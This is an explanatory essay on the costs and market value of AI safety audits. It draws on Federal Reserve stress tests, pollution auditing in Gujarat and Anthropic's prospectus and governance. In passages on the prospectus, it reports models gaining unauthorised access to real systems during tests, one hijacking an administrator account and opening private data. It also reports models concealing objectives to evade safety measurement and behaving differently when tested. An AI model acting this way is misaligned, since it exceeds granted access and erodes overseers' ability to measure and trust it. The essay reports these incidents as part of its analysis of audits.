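Suppose a bank has $500 billion of assets, weighted by their risk, and $30 billion of capital. In two simulated years of recession it earns $20 billion before losses and loses $35 billion on bad loans. It ends with $15 billion of capital, or 3 percent of its assets. If supervisors require 4 percent, the bank has a capital gap of $5 billion.

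In its 2026 stress test of 32 banks, the Federal Reserve (2026) assumed 10 percent unemployment and falls of about 30 percent in house prices and 39 percent in commercial property prices. It also tested banks with large trading businesses against a sudden market shock. In June, the Federal Reserve (2026) announced that the banks would lose more than $708 billion in this scenario, but that their combined capital ratio would fall by only 1.6 percentage points and stay above the minimum.

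A bank's stress test result normally determines its "stress capital buffer", the extra capital it must hold against losses, according to the Miami Herald. This buffer is the banking equivalent of a remediation cost. If a test raised the requirement by one percentage point, the bank in the example would need another $5 billion from shareholders. If shareholders require a return of 10 percent and lenders 5 percent, replacing $5 billion of debt with shares costs up to $250 million a year. The true cost is probably lower, because investors should accept a lower return from a safer bank.

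### What investors learned in 2009

Supervisors ran the first of these stress tests during the financial crisis, when investors did not know which banks could survive. They tested the 19 largest banks at the same time and with the same assumptions, and published each bank's result on 7 May 2009. Ten banks needed a combined $75 billion in additional capital. They had until November to raise it, and the government offered capital to any bank that could not raise it privately.

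Morgan, Peristiani and Savino (2014), in *The Information Value of the Stress Test*, used an event study to find out whether the results were news. The sample had 18 banks, because one of the 19 had no listed shares. An early version, Peristiani, Morgan and Savino (2010), in *The Information Value of the Stress Test and Bank Opacity*, gives these average abnormal returns over three days:

| Event | Nine banks with a gap | Nine banks without |
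|---|---|---|
| Officials explain how they will use the results, February | 24.6% | 1.9% |
| Officials publish the results, May | 12.8% | 3.1% |

In February, before anyone outside the government had seen any results, the shares of the banks that would later fail the stress tests rose far more than those of the other banks. Investors had evidently worked out which banks were weak. They had feared that the government would nationalise those banks and wipe out the shareholders, but the Federal Reserve's chairman, Ben Bernanke, indicated that week that it would not.

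It seems odd that shares in the weak banks rose again in May, when supervisors confirmed that they were short of capital. But only the unexpected part of each gap was news:

abnormal return = a + b × (actual gap − expected gap),

where b is negative. Suppose every $1 billion of new capital costs a bank's existing shareholders $0.2 billion, because new investors buy in cheaply. If investors expect a gap of $10 billion, the bank's value falls by $2 billion before the test. If the gap turns out to be $6 billion, its value rises by $0.8 billion, although it has failed. In 2009 analysts had expected a total gap of $100 billion to $200 billion, so $75 billion was good news.

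Peristiani and colleagues could not observe what investors expected of each bank, so they used the bank's share price reaction in February as a substitute. They reasoned that only banks with an expected gap had anything to gain from Bernanke's reassurance. After they adjusted for this reaction, banks with larger gaps had lower returns in May. The researchers concluded that investors already knew which banks had gaps but learned from the size of the gaps.

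That conclusion rests on 18 banks and an indirect measure of expectations. The study also used data from 2006 and 2007 to estimate how each bank's shares normally move with the market. Shares in a bank close to failure are usually much more volatile than they were in good times, so some of the large returns may reflect the general recovery of 2009.

The test seems to have made borrowing cheaper for the weak banks. When the results came out, the yearly price of insuring their debt against default fell by 0.59 percentage points relative to that of the stronger banks. A bank refinancing $100 billion at a rate 0.59 points lower would save $590 million a year. But the government backed the test with an offer of capital, which an AI audit would not include.

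The larger reaction in February suggests that investors in AI companies may also care less about an audit's findings than about what the government will do with them. If the FRONTIER Act passed, the later regulations on mandatory repairs could move share prices more than any single assessment.

### Reactions to later tests

If one bank's shares rise by 3 percent on its stress test result and another's fall by 3 percent, the average reaction is zero even though investors learned something about both. Flannery, Hirtle and Kovner (2017), in *Evaluating the information in the federal reserve stress tests*, therefore averaged the absolute values of the banks' abnormal returns, which gives 3 percent in this example.

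The working paper Flannery, Hirtle and Kovner (2015) covers nine dates between 2009 and 2015 when the Federal Reserve published stress test results, with 17 to 23 tested banks on each date. The banks' share prices moved by an average of 2.75 percent over three days. Some of that movement is ordinary fluctuation, but prices moved more than in the preceding months on all nine dates, and significantly more on seven. Trading volume also rose.

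Shares of other large banks that the Federal Reserve had not tested moved by 2.38 percent on average. The moves were largest for untested banks whose shares usually moved with those of tested banks, so investors were probably learning about the whole industry. An audit that found a fault in one AI developer's safeguards might likewise lower the share price of a rival that trains its models in a similar way.

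Based on Anthropic's market value at the end of its first day of trading, a 2.75 percent move in its shares would be worth about $48 billion, 64 times the cost to shareholders of the highest audit bill estimated earlier. But bank stress test results are probably more informative for investors, because they concern the bank's own losses and often determine whether it can pay dividends.

There is less evidence that the later tests lowered banks' cost of capital. Flannery and colleagues found a significant change in the price of default insurance only in 2009. *Regulatory stress testing and bank performance*, which covers 12 American and European tests from 2010 to 2018, found that this price fell for banks that passed and rose for banks that failed. Both findings could be right if investors react more to a clear pass or fail than to the details, or if the European results were more surprising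 than the American ones.

Federal Reserve employees wrote most of the two American studies, so they were evaluating their own institution's work, but they still reported unfavourable results, such as the lack of a reaction in default insurance after 2009. Flannery and colleagues also looked for harm, such as private analysts no longer studying the banks once the government published its own figures. They found little, and the original tested banks gained about four more analysts each than other large banks did.

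### Banks' objections and the new rules

Banks complain that they cannot see how the Federal Reserve produces its stress test results, and that their capital requirements change too much from year to year. A bank that can't predict next year's requirement may hold spare capital as a precaution. In December 2024, industry groups representing banks such as JPMorgan Chase and Goldman Sachs sued the Federal Reserve for more transparency and a say in the process, according to 鲍's Chinese-language report, *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*.

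The Federal Reserve had already said it would revise the tests. Its *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) invited comments on the models behind them, and the Federal Reserve (2026) adopted final rules on 30 September 2026. Every year it will now ask for public comment on its scenarios, and it will average each bank's results over two years, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*.

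The averaging begins in 2028. The Federal Reserve expects the changes to cut the yearly variation in capital requirements by about half without materially changing their overall level. Averaging alone would achieve roughly the same reduction if a bank's results varied independently from year to year. But if a bank's condition suddenly worsens, its capital requirement will at first rise by only half as much as it would without averaging. An AI developer may replace its main model several times in two years, so an average of its audit results would reflect models that customers no longer use.

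Michael Barr, the only governor who voted against the rules, warned that they would significantly weaken the tests and make banks less resilient. Christopher Appel, a former Federal Reserve official, called the test an increasingly hollow exercise. All the large banks passed in 2026 and then returned a record amount of money to shareholders. The results could mean that the banks are strong or that the test has become easy, and investors learn little from a pass that everyone expected.

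Publishing the stress-test models involves a trade-off that AI auditors will also face. A bank that knows the models can plan its capital better, but it can also move its risks where the models don't count them. An AI developer that knew the exact test questions could train its model to answer them. Auditors could prevent this by publishing their standards and methods but keeping the questions secret, though developers would then have to trust the auditors more.

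### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Unlike bank supervisors, most private auditors depend on the companies they examine for their next contract, and in Gujarat this made many of their reports worthless.

Since 1996, Gujarat has required factories with a high potential for pollution to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visits in three seasons, measures the pollutants in the factory's smoke and wastewater, and reports to the state regulator. The rules looked strict. Auditors needed a certificate, which they could lose for a false report, and could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. The regulator could close a factory or cut off its electricity.

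Factories paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average for an audit, but doing the work properly cost about 40,000 rupees at a typical textile plant. Many auditors apparently saved money by skipping measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system on 473 factories over two years. They left about half of the factories under the old rules and changed four things for the others:

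1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees ($900).
3. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20 percent of the auditor's readings.
4. In the second year, the most accurate auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate 35,000.

The researchers also sent engineers to some of the factories under the old rules. Auditors there had reported that 93 percent of the readings for soot and dust met the legal limit, and most of the reported values were just below it. The engineers found that 59 percent of the readings were above the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported compliance in 29 percent of readings.

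The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more pollution under the new one, so the improvement came from the incentives and not from hiring more honest people.

The factories' average pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings normally vary). Almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. This matches how the regulator punished violations, which gave mainly the worst polluters a reason to make repairs once reports were honest. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 percent of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 percent where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

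A few extremely dirty factories under the old rules account for part of the difference. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the estimated fall in pollution shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. They introduced the changes together, so they couldn't measure the effect of each one, but reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. The new system also didn't make factories take part. In both groups, about three in ten filed no audit report in a typical year. AI developers in Illinois could likewise skip their audits, because the fines there are small.

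### Why an honest audit costs more

The new fee was about $420 higher than the old price. Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the full extra cost at $1,300 per factory, including repeat visits and new pollution equipment but not the cost of running that equipment. They put the benefits at $7,300 per factory. Most of the benefits would go to people who breathe the air and use the water, so an honest audit could be good for Gujarat and still lower the value of a factory.

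An AI developer that chooses its own auditor faces the same temptation to hire a lenient one. Suppose its safeguards have a fault that would cost $50 million to repair. A lenient auditor charges $0.5 million and has a 20 percent chance of reporting the fault, while a strict one charges $2 million and has a 90 percent chance. Including the expected repair, the lenient audit costs $10.5 million and the strict one $47 million. Hiring the lenient auditor therefore saves the developer $36.5 million, of which $35 million comes from the lower expected repair cost and $1.5 million from the lower fee.

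Shareholders would still prefer the strict auditor if they expected the unrepaired fault to cost them more than $50 million, for example through a shutdown like Boeing's. They would prefer the lenient one if most of the harm fell on outsiders. A low price for AI audits could therefore be a bad sign, as it was in Gujarat.

### What the AI bills borrow from Gujarat

The table compares the two systems in Gujarat with the Illinois audit and the FRONTIER Act's adequacy assessment.

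| | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Who checks the auditor's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old rules | Factory | Factory | Regulator, rarely |
| Gujarat, new rules | Researchers, at random | Central fund | Engineers repeat 20% of readings |
| Illinois | Developer | Developer | No dedicated inspector |
| FRONTIER Act assessment | Developer, from licensed bodies | Developer | Commerce Department can order another assessment |

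Illinois bans fees that depend on the result, but an auditor who wants the contract again next year still has a reason to please the client. The FRONTIER Act's threat to revoke licences may be a stronger deterrent, but auditors in Gujarat could also lose their certificates, and that threat did little while no one checked their readings. California's Assure Act comes closest to the Gujarat experiment because the state would assign the evaluators. None of these measures appears to require random repeat tests or pay auditors for accuracy.

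Those safeguards would be cheap for large developers. If ten developers each paid $2 million into a common fund and a second auditor repeated a fifth of the work, the repeat tests would add $400,000 to each developer's bill. For Anthropic, that is less than a thousandth of a percent of yearly revenue.

Finding suitable auditors would be harder. An auditor needs time to learn a developer's systems, and changing auditors every year would expose the developer's secrets to more people. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for several years in industries like this. With so few AI auditors, some developers might also draw one that lacks the skills to test their models.

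Two honest AI evaluators may reach different results on the same model, whereas engineers measuring pollution from the same chimney should get similar numbers. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, depended heavily on how it counted cheating. Until evaluators agree on methods, an accuracy bonus might reward them for copying each other. Repeat checks would work better for plain facts, such as whether a developer ran the tests it promised or how long it ran them.

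### What a redacted report would tell investors

The Gujarat readings show how far a reader can trust a clean report without being able to check it. Under the old rules, about 56 percent of readings truly met the legal limit. If auditors never reported a compliant reading as a violation, a reading they reported as compliant had about a 66 percent chance of being so. Under the new rules, about 62 percent of readings truly met the limit, and on the same assumption, a reading reported as compliant had about a 92 percent chance of being so.

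Suppose investors in an AI developer faced the same odds, and a hidden fault would lower the company's value by 10 percent. A clean report would raise the share price by about 1 percent under the old rules and about 3 percent under the new ones. The odds for AI developers are unknown, but the example shows why a sound company might benefit from not being able to choose its auditor.

Redaction makes even an honest report less informative. A developer has good reason to remove some material from its public Illinois report, such as a working method for getting around a model's safeguards, because it would be dangerous to print. Investors therefore cannot assume that every redacted passage contains bad news. A developer with a serious fault can hide it among legitimate secrets, and investors will value sound and unsound companies more alike. Shares in companies with weak financial controls reacted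 partly to how vaguely managers described the problem, so investors may also penalise a developer for a vague report.

An audit report can leave out technical details and still be useful to investors. The auditor could state how many serious faults it found, how many the developer has repaired, which systems it was not allowed to examine, and whether any finding delayed a release. If every developer published these facts in the same form, investors could compare developers as they compare banks tested against the same hypothetical recession. Without this information, a developer's share price might hardly move on the day its report appears, even if the auditor had found something important.

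Findings that investors never see can still affect a company's value. The auditors in Gujarat reported to the factory and the regulator, and the dirtiest factories cleaned up because they feared the regulator. If AI assessors send honest reports to a government that acts on them, investors may expect fewer accidents without reading the reports. Investors would have to trust the government as well as the assessors, and it would take them years to find out whether that trust was justified.

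## Anthropic's prospectus and the price investors paid

Until the first Illinois audits in 2028, investors have to judge a frontier developer mainly by what it discloses about itself. The most detailed disclosure so far is Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October and amended in November before selling shares to the public. The risk factors, which list what could go wrong for shareholders, take up about 69,800 words. The equivalent sections were 50,400 words at Quantinuum, a quantum computing company, and 15,600 at Meta, according to Mills (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*.

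### Costs that Anthropic names and costs it counts

Anthropic tells investors that it campaigns for rules that would raise its own costs. In passages quoted in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026), it warns that such rules could increase its compliance work, limit what it can build or sell, affect "how and when we develop or release new models" and slow its growth. It also says that regulators have used its disclosures as grounds for closer scrutiny than less transparent competitors receive, and that its political positions could provoke a backlash.

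The backlash had already begun with the Pentagon's supply-chain label. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that after the August ruling in Anthropic's favour, a divided appeals court upheld the label in September, and that Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. Anthropic warns that the dispute could harm its reputation however the litigation ends.

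Mowshowitz doubted that Anthropic would slow down alone, but he concludes from the same close reading that it will accept embedded evaluators even if its rivals do not. Both views fit the earlier estimates, which put the highest audit bill at $100 million a year and the cost of a single 90-day delay that competitors did not share at $3 billion.

In a letter at the front of the prospectus, the founders also write that Anthropic held back its most capable model until it had satisfactory safeguards, "forgoing substantial revenue and ceding ground to competitors" (quoted in Gadinis 2026). Neither this passage nor the passages on regulation give an amount for the cost.

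The prospectus reports computing costs much more precisely than safety costs. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) describes the amendment of 2 November, which added third-quarter results. The table compares the amendment's figures with the safety costs.

| Cost | What Anthropic disclosed |
|---|---|
| Long-term commitments, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure | About $895.4 billion |
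| Computing power rented at short notice, third quarter | $5.0 billion |
| Matching employees' donations, third quarter | $2.0 billion, not in cash |
| Complying with the safety rules it supports | May rise |
| Holding back its most capable model | "Substantial" revenue |
| Releasing models later because of regulation | May slow growth |
| A catastrophic accident | May exceed what the whole insurance industry can cover |

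Investors cannot infer from the missing figures whether the costs are large or small. Accounting rules require companies to report the payments specified in their contracts for computing power, but no one has signed a contract for an Illinois audit, and Congress has not passed the FRONTIER Act. An audit bill of $10 million would also be too small to matter to Anthropic's shareholders. Regular delays would matter, and Anthropic could have published a range for their cost, but forecasting the cost of its own caution would have given shareholders a figure to object to.

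Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $17.0 billion in the third quarter. If it has no taxable profit for now, the highest audit bill would lower its value by up to $1 billion, rather than the $750 million estimated earlier.

### What the warnings mean for an auditor

Anthropic warns in its prospectus that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and attributes this concern to people inside and outside the company. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic mentions the danger only briefly and in the passive voice, and that it plays down both the risk and its willingness to pay for safety. The founders' letter doesn't play these down, though it is vague about them.

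Other warnings describe specific incidents. Mills reports that four of Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. One used a password it had found to take over an administrator's account, then opened a person's private information. Anthropic found no evidence that the models had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks.

Anthropic also tells investors that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, for example by concealing their objectives, so its ability to measure their alignment "may decline". The models write a growing share of the company's code and do some of its safety research. An auditor who relied on the company's own tests and records would therefore be using evidence that the company says may become less reliable. The auditor could run more independent tests, which would raise the price of the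 audit, or reach weaker conclusions, which would make the audit less valuable to investors.

The warning about insurance affects shareholders more directly, because if no insurer can cover a catastrophe, the company has to pay for it until its money runs out. That raises L, the share of the company's value that a disaster would destroy. The lack of insurance also makes audits more valuable, if Brundage and colleagues are right that reliable safety data would persuade insurers to offer more cover.

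Chakravorti (2026) objects in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* that the filing covers risks to investors at length but risks to everyone else only briefly. Prospectuses are supposed to focus on risks to investors, so even a complete one would leave out much of the harm that safety audits are meant to prevent.

### Who could approve a safety cost

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and against a stated purpose, which in Anthropic's case is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The company also divides votes and profits among several classes of shares:

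| Class | Main holders | Votes | Right to profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors | One per share | Yes |
| N | Business partners | None, unless the law requires them | Yes |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the directors | No |
| F | A company belonging to the seven founders | 50.1% on general matters, including the other directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

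The Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to consist of independent trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic. According to Stokel-Walker's *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026), it has places for five trustees and can appoint and remove four of the seven directors. The founders' single Class F share outvotes all other shareholders in choosing the remaining three. Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* reports Anthropic's warning that shareholders may find it difficult to replace directors and managers.

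If repairing a weakness found by an assessor delayed a model by 60 days while rivals went ahead, Anthropic would lose $2 billion on the earlier assumptions. Directors of an ordinary company could approve the delay if they believed it would protect later profits, and courts rarely overrule such judgements. Anthropic's directors could approve it even if they expected most of the benefit to go to the public. Gadinis cites a July 2026 decision in which a Delaware court held that directors of ordinary companies must focus solely on shareholders' wealth, while those of public benefit corporations must balance it against other interests.

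Angry shareholders could sell their shares, but they could not vote the directors out or back a hostile buyer who promised faster releases. Anthropic also has little need to raise money from them soon. Mowshowitz counted $131 billion on hand in October, and the company expected to net about $117 billion more from the public offering and a concurrent private share sale, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). The $2 billion delay would use less than 1 percent of that total, although Anthropic's computing commitments are several times larger than the total.

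These arrangements allow Anthropic to be cautious but don't require it to be. Mowshowitz points out that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and thinks it looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar, told Stokel-Walker that relying on five people was "a gamble of sorts" on their character. The founders helped choose the first trustees.

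Frazier also could not find a clear rule in the prospectus on who decides whether to release a dangerous model. Under OpenAI's rule, the chief executive or a delegate normally decides, but a safety committee of the nonprofit that controls the company can halt a release, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. An outside assessor would know whom to persuade at OpenAI, but at Anthropic that might depend on which executives and directors were paying attention.

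Shareholders have reason to dislike this structure, because the founders could use it to spend the company's money on caution that brings shareholders nothing, or to keep bad managers in place. But an investor who fears a disaster may value directors who can ignore a falling share price. The earlier estimates allow a rough comparison. If the structure led Anthropic to release a model 90 days late every year while rivals released on time, it would lower the company's value by $30 billion, or 1.7 percent. The structure would offset that loss if it lowered the yearly chance of losing 30 percent of the company's value by about 0.6 percentage points. Nobody can measure so small a change in risk, so investors who agree on all the facts could still disagree about whether the structure deserves a discount.

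### The offering and the first weeks of trading

In the amendment of 10 November, Anthropic estimated that it would sell shares at $70 to $78 each, but it sold them at $83. The shares rose 17 percent on 19 November, their first day of trading, which valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press (*Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026). The next day they closed at $88.91, Zinner reports, about 8 percent below the first day's close.

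The shares then fell below the offer price within a week, according to Terrats (2026) in *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?*. By 4 December they were at around $120, about 45 percent above the offer price, according to the Fortune article *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026).

The $1.75 trillion valuation is hard to reproduce. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Sets a $70 to $78 Price Range* (2026), a blog post based on the amendment, reports that about 13.1 billion shares would exist after the offering, and that employees and others could receive another 2.8 billion through options and similar awards. At the first day's closing price of about $97, those 13.1 billion shares were worth $1.27 trillion, and all 15.9 billion were worth $1.55 trillion. Anthropic sold more shares than it had planned on 10 November, but probably too few to explain the difference.

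On the lowest count, the costs that earlier sections give as a share of Anthropic's value should all be about 40 percent higher. The highest audit bill would cost shareholders 0.06 percent of the company's value instead of 0.04 percent, and a 90-day delay every year would cost 2.4 percent instead of 1.7 percent. Neither change affects the earlier conclusions.

Anthropic's shares rose 17 percent on the first day, which is close to normal. Companies and their banks usually set an offer price below what they expect the market to pay, and the average first-day rise in America since 1980 is a little under 20 percent, according to the finance professor Jay Ritter. The rise therefore does not show that investors dismissed the warnings. It gave buyers of the 980 million shares in the public offering a paper gain of almost $14 billion, enough to pay the highest audit bill for nearly 140 years.

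### Why the price contains no separate figure for audits

An investor who pays $97 for a share reveals only what the share is worth to them with all factors taken together, including growth, competition, computing costs, audits and governance. Many combinations of these factors lead to the same price, and the table gives three invented examples.

| Value per share without either effect | Effect of audits and delays | Effect of governance | Price |
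|---|---|---|---|
| $97 | None | None | $97 |
| $110 | –2% | –10% | $97 |
| $92 | –2% | +8% | $97 |

To tell these cases apart, a researcher would need to know the figure in the first column to within a few percent, and no one knows it that precisely. Even after the June shutdown ended, FutureSearch's pessimistic and median estimates of the company's value were almost $400 billion apart. The shares fell 8 percent on their second day of trading, which removed more than $100 billion of value, over three times the estimated cost of releasing every model 90 days late.

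Some buyers also had reasons to invest beyond the return on the shares. Google bought shares for about $10 billion, and in return Anthropic gave up the right to request the same amount of financing from Google later. Broadcom, which supplies Anthropic with computing equipment, bought about $1 billion of shares. A supplier may pay more than an ordinary investor would because it also earns money when its customer grows.

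Researchers will not be able to measure the value of a vote by comparing the prices of Class A and Class N shares. Class N shares generally become Class A shares when their holder sells them to an outsider, so they will have no separate market price. If they did, the difference would measure what investors pay for voting rights, because the two classes have identical rights to profits but only Class A shares normally have votes. The difference would probably be small, since a vote is worth little when the founders have 50.1 percent of the votes.

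Comparing Anthropic with other companies does not work well either. Alphabet (Google's parent) and Meta also train frontier models, but they earn most of their money from advertising, and their founders hold shares with extra votes.

Analysts have not filled the gap. PitchBook (2026), which sells data on private companies, scored Anthropic's governance, but the score does not convert into dollars per share. It gave Anthropic 8.0 before the prospectus became public and expected the score to end up between 5.5 and 8.5, so it evidently thought bad news on governance could lower the score far more than good news could raise it. The main open questions were whether Dario and Daniela Amodei, the chief executive and president, would have founder control and whether the trust would keep its role. According to the prospectus, the answer to both is yes.

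A Morningstar analyst did not see regulation as a hurdle in itself, but "regulation" can mean both audit fees and rules that delay releases. The analyst's view is reasonable for audit fees, which are tiny next to Anthropic's revenue. It would be harder to defend for a rule that often delayed releases.

### How investors have priced unequal votes

Evidence from other companies suggests that founder control lowers a company's value, though the effect may not appear at first. *Extreme Governance* (Gompers, Ishii and Metrick, 2010) studied American companies with two classes of shares. In most companies, managers who own more shares have both more votes and a larger claim on profits, but two share classes allow researchers to separate the two effects. The paper found that companies were worth more when insiders had a larger claim on profits, and less when insiders had more votes.

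Founders might keep extra votes because their company is unusual in other ways, so the researchers repeated the test using characteristics that predict whether a company has two share classes but should not directly affect its value. The estimates were similar but less certain.

Anthropic's Class F share is an extreme case because it has 50.1 percent of the general votes and no claim on profits. The founders own other shares, but each has pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity and can do so without losing the vote, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026). By Gompers and colleagues' results, that should lower the company's value over time, since the founders would keep the same votes while their stake in its profits shrank. But the companies in that sample were largely ones whose insiders used control to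 benefit themselves or their families. Founders who give their money away may be less tempted to enrich themselves and more willing to give up profit for safety.

In *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation*, Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste followed dual-class companies from the time they listed. At first investors valued them more highly than similar companies with one class of shares, but the premium tended to disappear within six to nine years. Perhaps a founder's vision matters most while a company is young, or investors underestimate how long the founder will stay in control. Either explanation suggests that Anthropic's high initial price is weak evidence that investors will always accept its structure. The founders' control has no fixed end date. According to Fortune, it lasts until the holding company has had fewer than three of them for 90 days.

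### How investors have priced warnings

American companies have had to include risk factors in their annual reports since 2005. Campbell and colleagues (2014) found in *The information content of mandatory risk factor disclosures in corporate filings* that companies facing more risk wrote more about it and gave more space to the kinds of risk they actually faced. This is evidence against critics' long-held suspicion that lawyers copy risk factors from one company to the next. Investors used the information. Companies with longer risk sections had more volatile share prices after publication, and a smaller gap between what well-informed and poorly informed traders knew.

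*The Benefits of Specific Risk-Factor Disclosures* (Hope, Hu and Lu, 2016) measures how specific companies' risk warnings are instead of how long they are. Its measure is the number of names, places, dates and amounts, counted by software, divided by the total number of words. When warnings were more specific, share prices reacted more strongly and analysts could assess the companies' risks better.

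Anthropic's sentence on the regulation it supports, which Lansing quotes in full, scores poorly on this measure because its 43 words include no names, dates or amounts. The account of four models breaking into real systems and the computing commitments score better. A long prospectus can contain a lot of information about some risks and almost none about others, so the total of 69,800 words is a poor guide to what investors learned about audits.

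Investors can also demand a higher return for a risk that companies describe only in words. In *Cybersecurity Risk*, Florackis and colleagues (2023) scored companies by how closely their warnings about cyberattacks resembled those of companies that hackers had attacked. Companies with high scores were more likely to suffer attacks later. Their shares returned up to 8.3 percent a year more than other companies' shares on average, but did badly when concern about cyberattacks was high. One would expect this pattern if investors wanted compensation for a risk that could hit many companies at once.

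Applying that figure to AI would be a mistake. Raising the cost of capital from 10 to 18.3 percent would cut the value of a company without growth by 45 percent, and investors who feared AI catastrophes that much would hardly have paid $83 a share. Many of the companies with high scores were in technology, which had a very good decade for other reasons. The method also relies on data from past victims, and no frontier developer has yet caused a catastrophe.

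Ordinary AI warnings have become common. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin et al., 2025) examined more than 30,000 annual reports from over 7,000 American-listed companies. The share that mentioned AI risks rose from 4 percent in 2020 to more than 43 percent in 2024, but many of the warnings were generic or contained little about how the company was reducing the risk. *AI Risk Disclosures in the S&P 500* (2025), by the Conference Board, a business research group, found that 72 percent of the large companies in that index disclosed a material AI risk in 2025, up from 12 percent in 2023. Because so many large companies now issue a warning, investors can learn little about any one of them from the fact that it does so.

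### Whether the warnings bind Anthropic

Mowshowitz calls most of a typical prospectus repetitious boilerplate but says some parts still matter. One way to find those parts is to look for text that changed when the facts changed. In its amendment of 2 November, Anthropic added that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of AI dramatically speeding up its research, which would trigger extra safety rules. By the end of the month, it said it had crossed that threshold. An investor who compared the amendment with the earlier version would have had several weeks' notice.

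American law also gives companies a reason to be accurate. People who buy shares in a public offering can sue the company if the prospectus contains a serious misstatement or is misleading because it leaves out a fact, without having to prove that the company meant to deceive them. A company can also mislead investors by describing something as a possibility when it has already happened. In 2021 a federal appeals court let shareholders sue Alphabet for warning of possible security problems after it had discovered a real one, and Alphabet later agreed to pay $350 million. The threat of such lawsuits may help explain why Anthropic described its models' break-ins as events rather than hypothetical dangers.

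But the duty covers only what the company tells investors. Anthropic would not break securities law by skipping a voluntary audit, shortening a delay or weakening its safety framework, as long as its statements about these things were true. Its duty to balance profit with the public interest is also limited, because in Delaware only shareholders who own enough shares can sue to enforce it. A person harmed by a model could not. The critics are therefore right that the warnings do not commit Anthropic to any particular safety measure.

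Mandatory audits could make the warnings more binding. At present, outsiders who doubt Anthropic's account of its safeguards have little evidence to challenge it. Gadinis thinks monitoring is the weakest part of the company's system, because Anthropic admits that its monitoring does not cover every use of its models and that the models sometimes behave differently when they detect a test. From 2028, an Illinois auditor could contradict a statement the company made to investors, and shareholders could cite the audit in court. A bad audit could therefore cost a listed company more than the repair and a $1 million fine. The prospect of an audit could also make managers more cautious about what they claim.

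Gadinis contrasts Anthropic's prospectus with the one SpaceX filed in June, after absorbing Elon Musk's AI company, xAI. SpaceX described the "Spicy" image mode and "Unhinged" voice mode of its chatbot, Grok, as features that give users more flexibility and control. Gadinis attributes the difference to how the two companies earn money. xAI relies heavily on advertising, so it gains when people spend more time with a less restrained chatbot. Anthropic sells mainly to businesses such as banks, insurers and drug companies, which want a predictable chatbot.

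If that is right, some of Anthropic's spending on safety also helps it sell. A reputation for safety that raised revenue by 1 percent would add about $680 million a year. If half of that remained after running costs, it would pay the highest audit bill three times. An advertising business would gain less from the same audit, so its shareholders would have more reason to object to the cost.

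## How share prices moved when AI rules were proposed

Too many things affect Anthropic's share price for its level to show what investors think of audits, but its change on a day of regulatory news might be more informative. On 30 November 2026, Amodei published a plan for strict federal rules and announced that Anthropic would slow down some of its own work. The shares then had their largest daily rise since the listing. EconoTimes reported a gain of 11.4 percent as of about 1:30 p.m. in New York, and a gain of 15.86 percent at the close in *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026).

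### What Amodei proposed

The rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, according to the summary by Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Amodei lists five principles:

1. Companies would assess the risks of every new frontier model when they start training it and when they start using it internally. They would also disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or private bodies they license, would test and audit the models. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk to the public, but only through a defined procedure.
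3. Embedded evaluators would have roughly the same access as employees. They would judge whether a company's safety practices are adequate and whether they work as described.
4. A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially.
5. Models above certain capability thresholds could not go into training or use without matching improvements in safety and security.

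This plan is stricter than the FRONTIER Act, which has no waiting period. It also offers companies less in return. Amodei, as quoted by Mowshowitz, says that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas, and that obeying the rules should not protect a company from lawsuits. Investors hoping for a single national standard would not get one from this plan.

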